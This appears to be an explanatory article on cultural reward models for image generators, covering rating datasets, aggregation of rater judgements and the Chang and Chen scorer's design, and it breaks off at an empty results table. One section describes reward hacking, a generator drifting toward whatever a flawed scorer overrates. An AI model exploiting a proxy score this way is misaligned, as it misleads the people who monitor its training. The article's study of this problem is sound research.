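# Learned reward models for cultural accuracy and acceptability in image generation

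## What a cultural reward model is and where it is used

Text-to-image models, or generators, are AI systems that produce a picture from a written prompt. A cultural reward model is a separate program that takes the picture and the prompt and returns a score for how well the picture fits the culture the prompt names or implies. Researchers train it on people's judgements of earlier pictures. Developers can then use its scores to adjust a generator so that it produces high-scoring pictures more often.

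A cultural reward model's score should capture cultural expectations that the prompt leaves unstated. *CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding". An image of a couple in wedding dress, facing each other, can match every word of this prompt. But if it shows no sacred fire or priest, a Hindu viewer may not see it as a wedding.

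Nayak and colleagues distinguish explicit expectations, which a prompt states, from implicit expectations, which it leaves unsaid but a member of the culture would expect to see. Their instructions to raters give the example of people offering flowers to a statue of Saraswati, the Hindu goddess of learning. The explicit expectations are the people, the act of offering, the flowers and the statue. The implicit ones include a temple or home altar, suitable clothes, and the goddess's usual attributes: a veena (a stringed instrument), white clothing and perhaps a swan nearby.

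Checking whether an image meets explicit expectations can also require cultural knowledge. For a prompt about families sharing dumplings at Chinese New Year, generators drew baozi, which are steamed filled buns. Although the prompt named the food, recognizing the mistake still required familiarity with both foods.

### Accuracy and acceptability

An image is culturally accurate if its objects, dress, practices and settings are plausible for the culture that the prompt names or implies. In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, Chang and Chen (2026) trained the main cultural reward model published that year. They allow for variation within a culture rather than assuming one correct picture of it, and they count details as errors if they clash with the setting, are missing or have no basis. Few subjects have a single correct depiction, though a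 landmark such as Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower does.

Cultural acceptability is whether members of the culture find the picture appropriate, and not offensive or demeaning. An accurate picture can still be unacceptable. In workshops described in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025), participants in Pakistan objected to generated pictures in which every man had a beard, because they echoed a Western stereotype. Any one of the pictures might count as plausible, since some Pakistani men do have beards.

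A picture can also be inaccurate without being demeaning. In *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025), a small Swiss group judged generated pictures of Switzerland, some of which wrongly showed lederhosen, the leather shorts of Bavaria in southern Germany. The one German-speaking Swiss evaluator marked these as incoherent, while the French-speaking evaluators did not notice. Nobody in the group flagged any picture as demeaning.

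The South Asian workshops suggest how the two ideas divide up. Participants there judged pictures on five dimensions:

- whether a unique object such as a landmark looked right;
- whether expected elements were missing;
- whether details belonged to the particular sub-culture (a Marathi sari differs from a northern one);
- whether the elements of a scene belonged together;
- what the picture connoted.

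The first four are mostly matters of accuracy. Connotation is where acceptability comes in.

Some studies ask raters about cultural accuracy and offence separately. *An image speaks a thousand words, but can everyone listen?* (2024) had people rate, from 1 to 5, whether an image represented their culture and whether it would offend. *CuRe* (2025) gave raters no rubric for its question about offence, but it gave them worked examples for stereotypes because people in a pilot had understood the word very differently.

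What a "cultural" scorer measures depends on the questions its raters answered. Chang and Chen define their target as plausibility, which concerns accuracy rather than acceptability. The closest they come to acceptability is a fixed instruction to penalise "generic visual stereotypes", but stereotypes are not always offensive. The Swiss evaluators, for example, found stereotypes in every picture but explained that these matched the idealised image Switzerland promotes to tourists.

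### How a generator makes a picture, and what fine-tuning changes

Most generators in this research are diffusion or flow models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, a neural network takes the current noisy image and a numerical encoding of the prompt, and estimates either how much of the image is noise (in a diffusion model) or the direction the image should move (in a flow model). The program applies part of that correction and repeats. Nayak and colleagues used 50 steps per picture for FLUX.1-dev and 40 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, two openly available generators.

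A generated picture of a Hindu wedding includes a fire if the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, link the words of the prompt to pictures that contain one. The network learned those links from captioned pictures during its original training, and it does not look up what a Hindu wedding involves when it generates an image.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. It changes the model's weights, so its effects carry over to later prompts. One approach is to train on good examples. *SCoFT* (2024) used 150 to 200 pictures for each culture, each with a hand-written caption. Its experiments showed that existing fine-tuning techniques worked poorly for something as abstract as culture. Training on so few pictures also risks overfitting, in which a model reproduces its examples instead of learning what they have in common.

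The other way is to train on a score. The generator makes pictures, the scorer rates them, and a training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make pictures like the higher-rated ones more likely. In *JoyAI-Image* (2026), for instance, developers generated a group of pictures for each prompt and trained the generator on how each picture scored relative to the others in its group. This method doesn't require correct example pictures, but it does require a reliable score.

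### What the reward model does, and why it replaces people

A reward model is trained on human judgements to give an image and its prompt a single score, which then serves as the target of further training. Chang and Chen built theirs from a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, by replacing its written answer with a score. They trained it on pairs of pictures using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one picture to the other. For children playing taiko drums at a Japanese summer festival, it gave 1.14 to the picture that raters preferred and 0.44 to another, where a rater complained that the sticks did not hit the drums.

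Learned reward models are used partly because having people rate pictures throughout training would be expensive. Nayak and colleagues had three people rate each picture and paid them $10 to $15 an hour. A hypothetical training run with 1,000 weight updates, 32 prompts per update and 16 pictures per prompt would produce 512,000 pictures. At one minute per rating, three raters per picture would need 25,600 hours, at a cost of $256,000 to $384,000. Chang and Chen report a scoring time of 0.21 seconds per picture on a single graphics card, which comes to about 30 hours for the same run.

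Delay is the harder problem. Each update changes the pictures the generator makes, so nobody can collect the ratings in advance. Training would have to stop 1,000 times while people rated the next 512 pictures. Developers therefore use a model to rate them. In *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), a fixed vision-language judge scores every candidate picture the generator makes during training.

CLIPScore, a widely used automatic measure, long predates cultural scores. It relies on CLIP, a model that places pictures and texts in a shared numerical space, and gives a picture a higher score the closer it lies to its prompt, so it measures overall resemblance. Chang and Chen argue that it is not very sensitive to small or rare cultural details. It also cannot directly register something the prompt never mentions, and it can reward a misreading of the prompt. *Culture in Action* (2025) describes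 an Indonesian hand game, similar to rock-paper-scissors, whose name translates as "elephant ant man". Generators drew literal elephants, and CLIPScore may well give those pictures high scores.

Newer rewards are far more capable, but they too mostly concern what the prompt states. *PromptEcho* (2026) proposes a reward that is high when a vision-language model, given the picture, can predict the words of the prompt. A missing sacred fire could lower that reward only indirectly, by making a word such as "Hindu" harder to predict. The judge in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* scores each aspect of a picture from 0 to 10 and skips any aspect the prompt has no requirement for, so it is unlikely to consider a fire that the prompt doesn't mention.

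Developers already use learned scores of this general kind to train image generators. *WeLM-Image* (2026) trains four separate reward models, for prompt agreement, aesthetics, text rendering, and visual naturalness (the absence of plastic-looking textures and other signs of a synthetic image). None of them scores culture, and researchers have so far used cultural scorers to evaluate images. Chang and Chen propose theirs as a training signal but did not tune a generator with it.

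### From judgement to generator in four steps

The full process has four steps, and a different kind of error can enter at each.

1. Judgements. People who know a culture rate or compare pictures. The main risks are asking the wrong people and asking the wrong question. Without its one German speaker, the Swiss group would have let the lederhosen pass. Irish evaluators living abroad took pictures of people drinking Guinness worse than those living in Ireland did, so recruitment affects what the data contain. Some reactions never reach the data at all: a participant in the workshops that Kiden and colleagues ran found the pictures "kind of off" and could not say why.

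2. Scorer. Researchers fit a model to the judgements. The scorer inherits the gaps of the vision-language model underneath it, and Chang and Chen accept this limit for very rare cultural objects. It can also learn a shortcut. If raters tended to approve of polished pictures, or of pictures full of recognisable symbols, the scorer may reward the polish or the symbols and miss what the raters cared about.

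3. Training. The generator produces pictures, the scorer rates them and the weights change. Developers may choose prompts that leave some cultures out, or combine the cultural score with an aesthetic one that outweighs it. Training also favours whatever scores highly, including pictures that the scorer overrates. Researchers use the term reward hacking for the result, a rising score with no matching improvement in the pictures, and *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is by its own account the first systematic study of it in this setting.

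4. Tuned generator. People use the result, and an error that began in the scorer is now a habit of the generator. Faults can also appear here that no single score would reveal. A scorer that takes one picture at a time can approve a bearded Pakistani man on each occasion, and the sum of those approvals is a country without a clean-shaven man in it. One workshop participant in Pakistan asked that one picture in four show a woman from a modern society. That is a request about a set of pictures, and a score for one picture cannot express it.

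Chang and Chen cover the first two steps, using judgements from Nayak and colleagues. Evidence about the third and fourth steps must come largely from general image reward models, and it is not yet known how far that evidence applies to culture.

### A proxy, and why training is hard on it

The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the considered view of people in the culture, and each stage of producing it loses some information about that view. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) borrow a description of these stages from the social sciences in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*. Researchers turn a loose concept into a precise definition, build an instrument that applies the definition, and use the instrument to produce measurements.

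Their own study shows how the first stage narrows what is measured. Blind and low-vision people in the United Kingdom helped them write criteria for pictures of a guide cane, but disagreed about whether red reflective tape on the cane was appropriate. The researchers left the tape out of the criteria. That was reasonable, but the resulting score does not account for a detail that mattered to some participants. The instrument adds further limits because, as Johnson and colleagues point out, an automatic measurement depends on the abilities and biases of the model that makes it.

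How much such an imperfection matters depends on how the scorer is used. For example, a scorer might slightly overvalue flower garlands in pictures of Indian weddings. If it is used to compare two generators that draw garlands about equally often, the error raises both average scores by a similar amount and the ranking holds.

The error has more effect when the scorer chooses which picture a user receives than when it only assigns scores. *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) makes this distinction for vision-language judges, which researchers usually check by their agreement with human ratings rather than by the pictures they return. A judge that favors garlands would sometimes return the wrong picture, but it could pick only from the three or four pictures the generator had already made.

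Training removes that limit. Pictures with more garlands score higher than the others in their group, so the generator's weights shift towards garlands. The next group contains more garlands, the pictures with the most garlands score highest again, and the weights shift further. This can continue as long as an extra garland raises the score and nothing else in the training counteracts it. The average score keeps rising, so anyone who watches only the score will think the generator is improving. An earlier test of the scorer would have given little warning, because it used pictures from untuned generators and few of those pictures had so many garlands.

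## The human judgements the score is learned from

Some of a scorer's errors come from the human judgements it learns from. Researchers decide who may rate, which pictures the raters see, what questions they answer and how to combine several answers into one label, and each of these decisions leaves something out.

Four collections of human judgements differ in what they cover and how they were gathered. Nayak and colleagues collected ratings of generated images of everyday scenes, and Chang and Chen later trained their scorer on those ratings. The survey for *CuRe* covers single items, such as a dumpling, a bridge or a well-known actor. Kiden and colleagues had small groups rate pictures of their own country and then discuss them. In *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) asked where particular hand gestures could cause offence.

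| Collection | What people judged | Who could rate | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nayak and colleagues | Generated scenes from 10 countries | People born and raised in the country and, except for China, living there | 3 |
| *CuRe* | Generated pictures of 300 items from 64 countries | Nationals of the country | 3 |
| Kiden and colleagues | Generated pictures of 8 countries | A researcher from the country and people that researcher recruited | About 3 |
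| Yerukola and colleagues | Existing images of 25 gestures, judged for 85 countries | People from the same region of the world | About 5 |

### Who counts as a member of a culture

Nayak and colleagues set the strictest rules for raters, who had to be born in the country whose pictures they rated, hold its nationality, live there and have spent most of their first 18 years there. They relaxed the residence rule for China because they would otherwise have found too few people. They recruited between 25 raters (Japan) and 83 (South Africa) per country through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants. The rules exclude people with only a distant connection to a place, but also migrants. A woman who was born in India and now lives in Canada could rate neither the Indian pictures nor the Canadian ones.

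*CuRe* also used Prolific but selected workers by nationality alone. It then asked each worker whether they identified with the culture of that country and with the culture of the country they lived in. According to *CuRe*, earlier studies had mostly assumed the answer without asking. The survey ran only in English, which also narrowed the pool. A Venezuelan worker, for example, had to be able to explain in English what was wrong with a picture of a Venezuelan dish.

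Finding gesture raters in all 85 countries would have been too difficult, so Yerukola and colleagues let people judge gestures for any country in their own United Nations geographical subregion, such as South-eastern Asia or Western Africa. The 268 raters came from 51 countries, so for at least 34 of the 85 countries, every judgement came from someone who lived in another country or had another background, usually that of a neighbouring country.

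Kiden and colleagues instead worked with very few people. A researcher from each of the eight countries rated the pictures, then invited two or three others from the same culture to do so. Thirteen of the 16 invited evaluators were women. Everyone wrote a short statement about their age and background, so readers can see whose opinion each rating records. Groups this small cannot represent a country, and the researchers acknowledge that their results show patterns but are not statistically reliable.

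### From written norms to rated pictures

*CULTURALFRAMES*, the collection by Nayak and colleagues, covers Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. Its prompts come from the Cultural Atlas entries on family, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates. The Atlas is an educational resource that describes the customs of Australia's migrant communities and draws on interviews with their members.

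The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to turn each passage into prompts. For example, one passage explains that Indians greet the eldest person first and that some touch an elder's feet as a sign of respect, and GPT-4o turned it into "Grandchildren touching grandfather's feet at an Indian temple". For etiquette and family life, the researchers instructed GPT-4o not to name the norm itself, so that an image generator would have to supply it. GPT-4o and a second model, Gemini, then removed prompts that were too abstract or did not fit the culture. Three people from the relevant country then judged whether they could observe each scene in their culture, and the researchers kept the scenes that at least two recognised. This left 983 prompts, 90 to 110 per country. About a third concern important dates.

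Each of four generators produced one picture per prompt: FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Google's Imagen 3 and OpenAI's GPT-Image. Imagen 3 refused 290 prompts, mainly because of its rules about depicting children, and GPT-Image refused five, leaving 3,637 pictures. The ratings of Imagen 3's pictures therefore leave out many scenes with children, which matters for a collection about families and festivals.

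Three people rated every picture, giving 10,911 sets of answers. Each rater saw the picture beside its prompt and answered four questions:

- **Alignment.** Does the picture match the prompt, including what the prompt leaves unsaid? The possible scores were 0, 0.5 and 1. Anyone who gave less than 1 had to say whether the fault was explicit, implicit or both, and explain it.
- **Stereotype.** Does the picture show a stereotype of your culture? Raters answered yes or no, and explained a yes.
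- **Quality.** Does the picture look natural and free of distortions? The scores were again 0, 0.5 and 1.
- **Overall score.** How well does the picture reflect the prompt, from 1 to 5?

The last question asks about the prompt, so a rater who finds a picture insulting could still give it a 5. The results fit this reading. Overall scores correlated more strongly with alignment (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean that the two order the pictures identically) than with quality (0.45) or the stereotype answer (−0.21). A scorer trained on the overall score would mostly learn whether a picture follows its prompt, and little about whether people in the culture mind it.

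The instructions for the stereotype question define a stereotype as a narrow, over-generalised or "inaccurate" view of the culture. A rater who follows this definition could answer yes because a picture repeats a cliché or only because it gets something wrong, and the answer does not show which.

### How often the pictures fell short

In 44% of cases, raters gave an alignment score below 1. Of those cases, 50.3% had only explicit faults, 31.2% had only implicit faults, and 17.9% had both. Nayak and colleagues' summary reports 68% for explicit expectations and 49% for implicit ones, which counts the cases with both kinds of fault in each figure. Those percentages are shares of the failures. Across all ratings, explicit faults appear about 30% of the time and implicit faults about 22%.

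The mix of explicit and implicit faults changes with better generators. GPT-Image had the highest average alignment, at 0.85, and its faults were split roughly evenly between the two types. Explicit faults were the largest group for Imagen 3 (0.79), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (0.66) and FLUX.1-dev (0.63). All four generators date from 2024 or 2025. If newer ones follow prompts more closely, which seems likely, failures to meet unstated expectations will probably make up a larger share of the remaining faults.

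Raters in different countries also complained about different things. In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two-thirds of the comments concerned something in the prompt that the picture had got wrong. In Japan and Iran only about a third did, and most concerned missing rituals, clothing or local settings. The pictures themselves may partly explain the difference. Raters in Europe and South America struggled to find anything in them that pointed to their own country, and among Imagen 3's pictures, only those of Asian countries formed distinct visual clusters.

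Agreement between raters was modest. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, was 0.32 for alignment, 0.28 for quality and 0.36 for the overall score. Nayak and colleagues point out that this is normal for the field. Their alignment figures range from 0.24 to 0.42 by country, while those of CUBE, an earlier set of cultural pictures, range from 0.09 to 0.58. The comparison is fair, but it also means that most of the data available for training a cultural scorer has low agreement.

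Using only one picture per prompt is a more serious limitation for judging stereotypes than for judging accuracy. Nayak and colleagues took 20 prompts whose pictures had drawn complaints and examined four FLUX.1-dev pictures for each. For every prompt, at least three of the four pictures had the same fault. But they accept that one picture is less adequate for stereotypes, because a stereotype often consists of the same thing appearing in picture after picture.

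### Stereotypes and offence need separate answers

The *CuRe* survey asked about stereotypes and offence separately, each on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (a lot). For offence, workers rated how offensive or harmful the picture seemed to them personally. The researchers gave no rubric here or in most of the survey because they did not want their own views to shape the answers.

The examples of stereotypes added after the pilot included intelligent people shown only as white men, large African cities shown as slums, and ordinary Palestinians shown as militants. These examples give workers a shared starting point but also steer their answers. They all concern how pictures show people or the places where they live, whereas 250 of the 300 items in *CuRe* are buildings, artworks, celebrations, clothes or foods, and it isn't obvious how a worker should apply the examples to an item such as a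 flatbread. The offence question avoids this steering, but two workers who both answer 3 may mean different things.

The community study by Kiden and colleagues shows how much the two answers can differ. Its evaluators rated 312 pictures from Google's Gemini, made with 13 prompts for each of eight countries. They wrote down what they expected to see before looking at any picture, then recorded, yes or no, whether each picture was stereotypical and whether it was demeaning.

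The evaluators found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and considered half of those demeaning as well. The groups differed widely. The Ugandan evaluators called 60% of their pictures demeaning, apparently because the pictures showed only rural and poor settings, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One of them feared that the pictures would put visitors off. The Nigerian group called 3% demeaning. The Swiss, who saw their own tourist advertising in the pictures, called all of them stereotypical and none demeaning.

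If a project merges the two answers into one label, "stereotypical or demeaning", every Swiss picture receives it, and so does the Ugandan picture of a grass-thatched hut. A scorer trained on that label would rate alpine scenery that nobody minded as badly as a picture that Ugandans found degrading. It also couldn't learn which Swiss pictures are better than others, since all of them carry the same label. If the project records only whether a picture is demeaning, every Swiss picture passes, including the clichéd ones. Keeping two labels avoids both problems and requires only one more question per picture.

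The share of pictures with stereotypes also depends heavily on the method. Raters in *CULTURALFRAMES* flagged between 10% and 16% of each generator's pictures, while Kiden and colleagues report nearly 75%. The two studies used different countries, generators and prompts, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from any one cause. But their procedures also differed in ways that probably matter. Prolific raters judged single pictures alone, while the community groups saw three pictures for each prompt. A rater may not flag one picture of a Mexican in an embroidered costume, but is more likely to notice the pattern after seeing three.

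### A dataset built around offence

Yerukola and colleagues designed their dataset around acceptability. Crossing one's fingers is a way to wish somebody luck in the United States but can be deeply offensive in parts of Vietnam, particularly to women. A picture can therefore offend because of one small detail that its prompt never mentions.

The researchers first used travel advice, workplace guides and anthropological studies to collect 181 pairs of a gesture and a country where it reportedly offends. Such sources rarely mention where a gesture is harmless, so the researchers asked two language models to suggest countries where gestures that offend Americans might be acceptable. The suggestions were often wrong, but people checked every pair. The researchers also collected judgements of all 25 gestures for the United States and Canada, to look for a Western bias in AI systems. The final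 set has 288 pairs and 1,408 judgements.

Each rater saw the gesture's name, a description, two images and the country. They rated the gesture "hateful", "offensive", "rude", "not offensive" or "unsure", stated how confident they were, and described what it means and in which situations it would be out of place. The instructions asked whether other people could see the gesture as offensive, taking into account religion, generation, history and the views of minorities. *CuRe* instead asked about the worker's own reaction. The two questions can get different answers from the same person, since a young man in Hanoi who doesn't mind crossed fingers may know that his aunt would.

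Yerukola and colleagues also use thresholds instead of a majority vote. They count a gesture as offensive in a country if at least three raters call it hateful, offensive or rude, or if at least one calls it hateful. They require only one "hateful" rating because few gestures receive more than one, and because a single such rating can indicate harm to a specific group. Four out of five raters labelled the quenelle, a gesture that resembles a Nazi salute, as hateful in France.

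In their published counts, at least one rater called the gesture hateful, offensive or rude in 221 of the 288 pairs, and at least one called it not offensive in 165. So at least 98 pairs, about a third, must have had raters on both sides.

The dataset is limited as training material for an image scorer because its raters judged cropped images of gestures. A scorer would have to recognise the same gestures in whole generated scenes, where hands are often small or badly drawn. The judgements are still useful for identifying a weakness in generators. When the researchers asked DALL-E 3, an OpenAI generator, for gestures with a given meaning in countries where the American version offends, it drew the American version 84.1% of the time.

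### When a country stands for a culture

Three of the four collections match raters to pictures by country, and the gesture dataset uses larger regions. Nayak and colleagues justify matching by country on the basis that people in one country share much everyday knowledge, but they admit that it can conflate culture with nationality. Matching by country is also practical, because recruitment platforms can filter by nationality and the Cultural Atlas has an entry for each country.

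The assumption fails most clearly for groups within a country. In the community study, an Igbo woman among the Nigerian evaluators did not recognise any of the Nigerian breakfasts as typically Igbo. A participant from Myanmar told Kiden and colleagues that he had tried almost every AI platform and could not get a picture that resembled his people, the Rohingya. Under a country-based scheme, any national of Myanmar could have judged those pictures, whether or not they were Rohingya.

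*CULTURALFRAMES* has similar cases. One of its prompts describes Sikh children in an Indian classroom, and a rater objected that Sikh girls do not wear turbans, though some do. Nayak and colleagues report recruiting from three community groups in each country, but they did not require raters of a Sikh scene to be Sikh. A confident mistake by a rater from outside the group counts as much in the data as an insider's correction.

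Minority customs can also be filtered out before anyone rates a picture. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least two of three people from the country recognised the scene. If one in five South Africans know a practice, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen raters recognise it is about 10%. The source material adds to this bias, because the Cultural Atlas explains each country to outsiders and so tends to describe what is typical of it. A scorer trained on the remaining prompts has no examples of the customs that were filtered out.

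### What averaging removes

Suppose a researcher asks ten people from a culture about two pictures. Six accept the first and four object to it, while all ten accept the second. Both pictures get the label "acceptable". Training a scorer on these labels gives it no basis for ranking the second picture higher, so training a generator on that scorer gives the generator no basis for favouring it.

With fewer raters, the label depends more on chance. If three people drawn at random rate the disputed picture, the probability that most of them accept it is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. In the other 35% of cases, the picture is labelled "unacceptable" only because of which raters were drawn. The label also depends on the rule for combining answers. With five raters, a rule that requires three objections rejects this picture about 32% of the time, and a rule that requires only one rejects it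 about 92% of the time.

Recording the average instead of the majority view helps, since the disputed picture then gets 0.6 and the other one 1.0. But the 0.6 does not show who objected. The four objectors may have unrelated complaints, or they may all belong to a religious minority whose dress the picture mocks. Averages also don't show how divided people were. On the alignment scale of *CULTURALFRAMES*, scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 have the same average as three scores of 0.5.

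Real disagreements between raters sometimes follow social differences such as age and gender. In *CULTURALFRAMES*, raters aged 45 and over gave an average alignment score of 0.68, against 0.75 for those aged 18 to 24, while random splits of the raters differed by only about 0.01. In Chile, women averaged 0.80 and men 0.68. The age gap there was larger still, with 0.77 for the youngest group and 0.45 for the oldest, but Chile had 35 raters with an average age of 31, so the lower figure probably comes from only a few people. In the Nigerian group of the community study, the only woman found one picture demeaning and the two men did not, so a majority vote would have discarded her answer. She was also the only member still living in Nigeria.

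There is still a good argument for averaging, because some disagreement is just error. In the *CuRe* survey, two Norwegian workers both noted that a picture meant to show a *bunad*, a traditional costume, showed a landscape instead, but one rated it 1 out of 5 and the other rated it 5. An American worker described a picture of cowboy hats as accurate but gave it 1, apparently having read the scale backwards. Averaging over many raters reduces the effect of such errors, but three raters per item are too few to reduce it much.

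Other disagreements fall somewhere between mistakes and differences of principle. Two Chinese raters complained that a picture did not show real Laba porridge, a festival dish with at least eight ingredients, but one scored it 0 and the other 0.5 because they differed about how much the fault mattered. From the scores alone, we cannot tell this case from a misread scale or a real conflict over values. We can with the raters' written reasons, so it is useful that Nayak and colleagues required one for every alignment score below 1.

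Selecting data for high agreement would be a poor solution. In the community study, the Pakistani group, all women of about the same age, had an average alpha of 0.53. The South Korean group had an average of 0.01 and the Nigerian group −0.06, slightly worse than chance. A project could get cleaner labels by recruiting people who resemble each other, but its scorer would then learn that group's taste while being labelled as representing the whole country.

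### Thick evaluation and the need for a number

Some researchers conclude that ratings are the wrong tool. The workshops in Pakistan and elsewhere in South Asia belong to an approach called thick evaluation, in which people from a culture discuss pictures at length and researchers record how they interpret them. As Kiden and colleagues summarise the argument, people contest and negotiate whether a picture represents a culture well, so a study should capture that process rather than treat the answer as a fixed fact to be measured.

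Their own study supplies some of the best evidence for this view. They had planned to build a benchmark from a checklist of cultural elements, but gave up the plan after workshop participants with expertise in culture warned against a universal test. Later, the Irish evaluators gave fairly positive emotional ratings to pictures of Irish families. Only in discussion did they explain that many of these pictures included alcohol, and that although the group had laughed about it, the repetition felt like a series of small insults. From the ratings alone, the pictures would have seemed fine. The evaluators gave low ratings to pictures of birthday parties, and again explained only in discussion that the generator had added leprechaun hats and shamrocks, as if for St Patrick's Day.

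In practice, training needs a number. An algorithm cannot rank pictures by the transcript of a discussion, and discussion groups could not judge pictures as fast as a training run produces them. If a developer refuses to reduce cultural judgement to a number, the generator will still train on other scores, such as aesthetics and agreement with the prompt, that take no account of culture.

This reply justifies using a number at the end of the process, but not discarding everything else at the beginning. Researchers can use discussions to find out which questions to ask before they pay thousands of people to answer them. They can store each rater's answer, background and reasons alongside the average, so that a later project can apply a different threshold or train separate scorers for separate groups. They can also show the tuned generator's pictures to discussion groups again and look for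 complaints that the score doesn't reflect. Kiden and colleagues combined ratings with discussion, and used the ratings to find where groups disagreed.

Even carefully collected ratings cannot capture some views. One workshop participant wanted generators to decline requests for pictures of a community that they have no information about, or that has chosen to keep its culture out of training data. In such cases the objection is to making the picture at all, and a rating of the picture's quality cannot record that.

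## How judgements become a score

Chang and Chen's scorer, the Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Model, is built on Phi-3.5-vision, an openly available and fairly small vision-language model with about 4.2 billion weights.

### From a picture and a prompt to a number

The model's visual encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projector then converts these lists into image tokens, which have the same form that the language model uses for words. The token for a patch at the edge of a drum holds information about the shapes and colours there, and some about the rest of the picture.

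Before every prompt, the scorer receives the same instruction to assess cultural authenticity, judging how well the picture fits both the explicit prompt and the unstated cultural context. The instruction lists the same five social areas as the *CULTURALFRAMES* prompts, from family life to festivals. Pictures should score lower if they contain stereotypes or elements that don't belong. The instruction names no country, so the scorer has to infer the culture from the prompt. That is easy for "Priest blessing herbs in German countryside church", but a prompt such as "a family eating breakfast" would contain no clue to the culture.

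The language model processes the text and image tokens together in a series of layers. The input ends with a marker, and the marker's final state (the numbers the last layer produces for it) can draw on everything before it. Many reward models calculate the score from this final state alone. Chang and Chen argue that small visual details, such as a drumstick that stops short of the drum, can fade through the layers. Their scorer therefore uses the final state to draw information from the image tokens as they were before the language model processed them. They call this step skip-connection cross-attention (SkipCA).

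In slightly simplified notation, let h be the final state and E the table of image tokens, with one row per token. The scorer calculates:

q = hW₁,  K = EW₂,  V = EW₃

a = softmax(qKᵀ / √m)

score = (aV) · w

W₁, W₂ and W₃ are tables of weights that the scorer learns in training. The query q represents what to look for in the picture. Each row of K describes one image token for comparison with the query, and each row of V holds the information from that token that can go into the score. Multiplying q by Kᵀ, which is K with its rows and columns swapped, gives each token a number for how well it matches the query. Dividing by √m, where m is the length of the query, keeps these numbers from growing too large. The softmax function turns them into positive shares, a, that add up to 1. The scorer then mixes the rows of V in those proportions (aV) and uses another list of learned weights, w, to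 turn the mixture into a single score.

For example, suppose a picture of taiko drummers had only three tokens, for the drumsticks, a child's face and the sky, with matching numbers of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function would give them shares of 67%, 24% and 9%, so the drumsticks would have the most influence on the score.

It follows from these formulas, though Chang and Chen do not discuss it, that the score is a weighted average of values, one for each image token. Each value depends only on the picture, and the prompt affects only the shares, which set how much each value counts. A patch of flames therefore has much the same value in a Hindu wedding as in a Swiss birthday party. Missing objects are harder to handle because they have no patch. A missing sacred fire can lower the score only if its absence changes the final state in a way that moves the shares towards patches with low values.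 The scorer may learn to do this, but it cannot directly deduct points for a missing object.

### Learning from pairs

Each training example is a *CULTURALFRAMES* prompt with two of its pictures, one of which people rated higher. Chang and Chen discarded about 9% of the pairs because the two human scores were too close, which left 3,323. They used about 70% of these (about 2,300 pairs) for training and the rest for choosing between model versions and for the final test.

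The raters judged each picture separately, so nobody chose between the two pictures in a pair. Chang and Chen also don't say which of the raters' answers they used as the human score.

Training uses the Bradley-Terry model. If s₁ is the score of the preferred picture and s₂ the score of the rejected one, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(s₂ − s₁))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The training loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is, is the negative natural logarithm of this probability:

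loss = −ln P

For the prompt about the German church, the scorer gave the preferred picture 1.22 and the other, which a rater said showed no church, 0.51. The difference is 0.71, so P = 1 / (1 + e^−0.71), or about 67%, and the loss is about 0.40. If both pictures had the same score, the probability would be 50% and the loss 0.69. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 33% and the loss would rise to 1.11.

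Training changes the weights to reduce the loss. The push on the difference between the two scores is proportional to 1 − P, so it is twice as strong for the swapped pair (0.67) as for the correctly ordered one (0.33). The push never reaches zero, but at a difference of 3 it is below 0.05, and training has little effect on that pair.

The loss treats the preferred picture as the right answer whether its human score was slightly or much higher. A large difference between the scorer's scores for two pictures therefore shows that it separates them clearly, but not necessarily that people felt strongly about them. For the same reason, the 67% does not mean that two-thirds of Germans would choose the first picture.

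The scores also have no fixed zero point. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. Training never compares pictures made from different prompts, because both pictures in a pair share a prompt. The scorer gave 0.87 to a rejected picture of feijoada, a Brazilian black bean stew, that showed green peas in a brown liquid. That is higher than the 0.51 for the picture without a church, but it doesn't mean the feijoada picture is better. A developer therefore can't treat every picture above a fixed score, such as 0.8, as acceptable.

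Another limit of the Bradley-Terry model is that it places all pictures for a prompt on one scale. If people prefer picture A to B and B to C, the model must predict that they prefer A to C. But a group may prefer C to A, because its members may care about different faults. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an alternative that gives each picture two numbers and can represent such circular preferences. It judged agreement with the prompt slightly better, with 66.1% of pairs correct against 65.2%. However, it can only compare pictures, not score one on its own, which makes it less convenient for training a generator.

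Chang and Chen left the visual encoder and the language model's original weights unchanged. They trained the projector, the attention step and a set of small additions to the language model made with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). These total about 308 million weights, or 7% of the model. Training ran on a single graphics card and took three passes through the data in batches of 16 pairs, or roughly 440 updates.

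There is some evidence that training only part of the model works better and is faster. When Zhou and colleagues trained all the language-model weights of the same base model to detect distorted images, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 86.3% and training took more than twice as long. But even 7% of the weights is a lot to train on so little data. Chang and Chen's scorer has over 130,000 trainable weights for every training pair, so it could easily learn accidental features of those pictures. Zhou and colleagues had 158,000 pairs for agreement with the prompt alone.

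### What each part contributes

Chang and Chen tested the design by removing or freezing one part at a time:

| Version | Pairs ranked correctly | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
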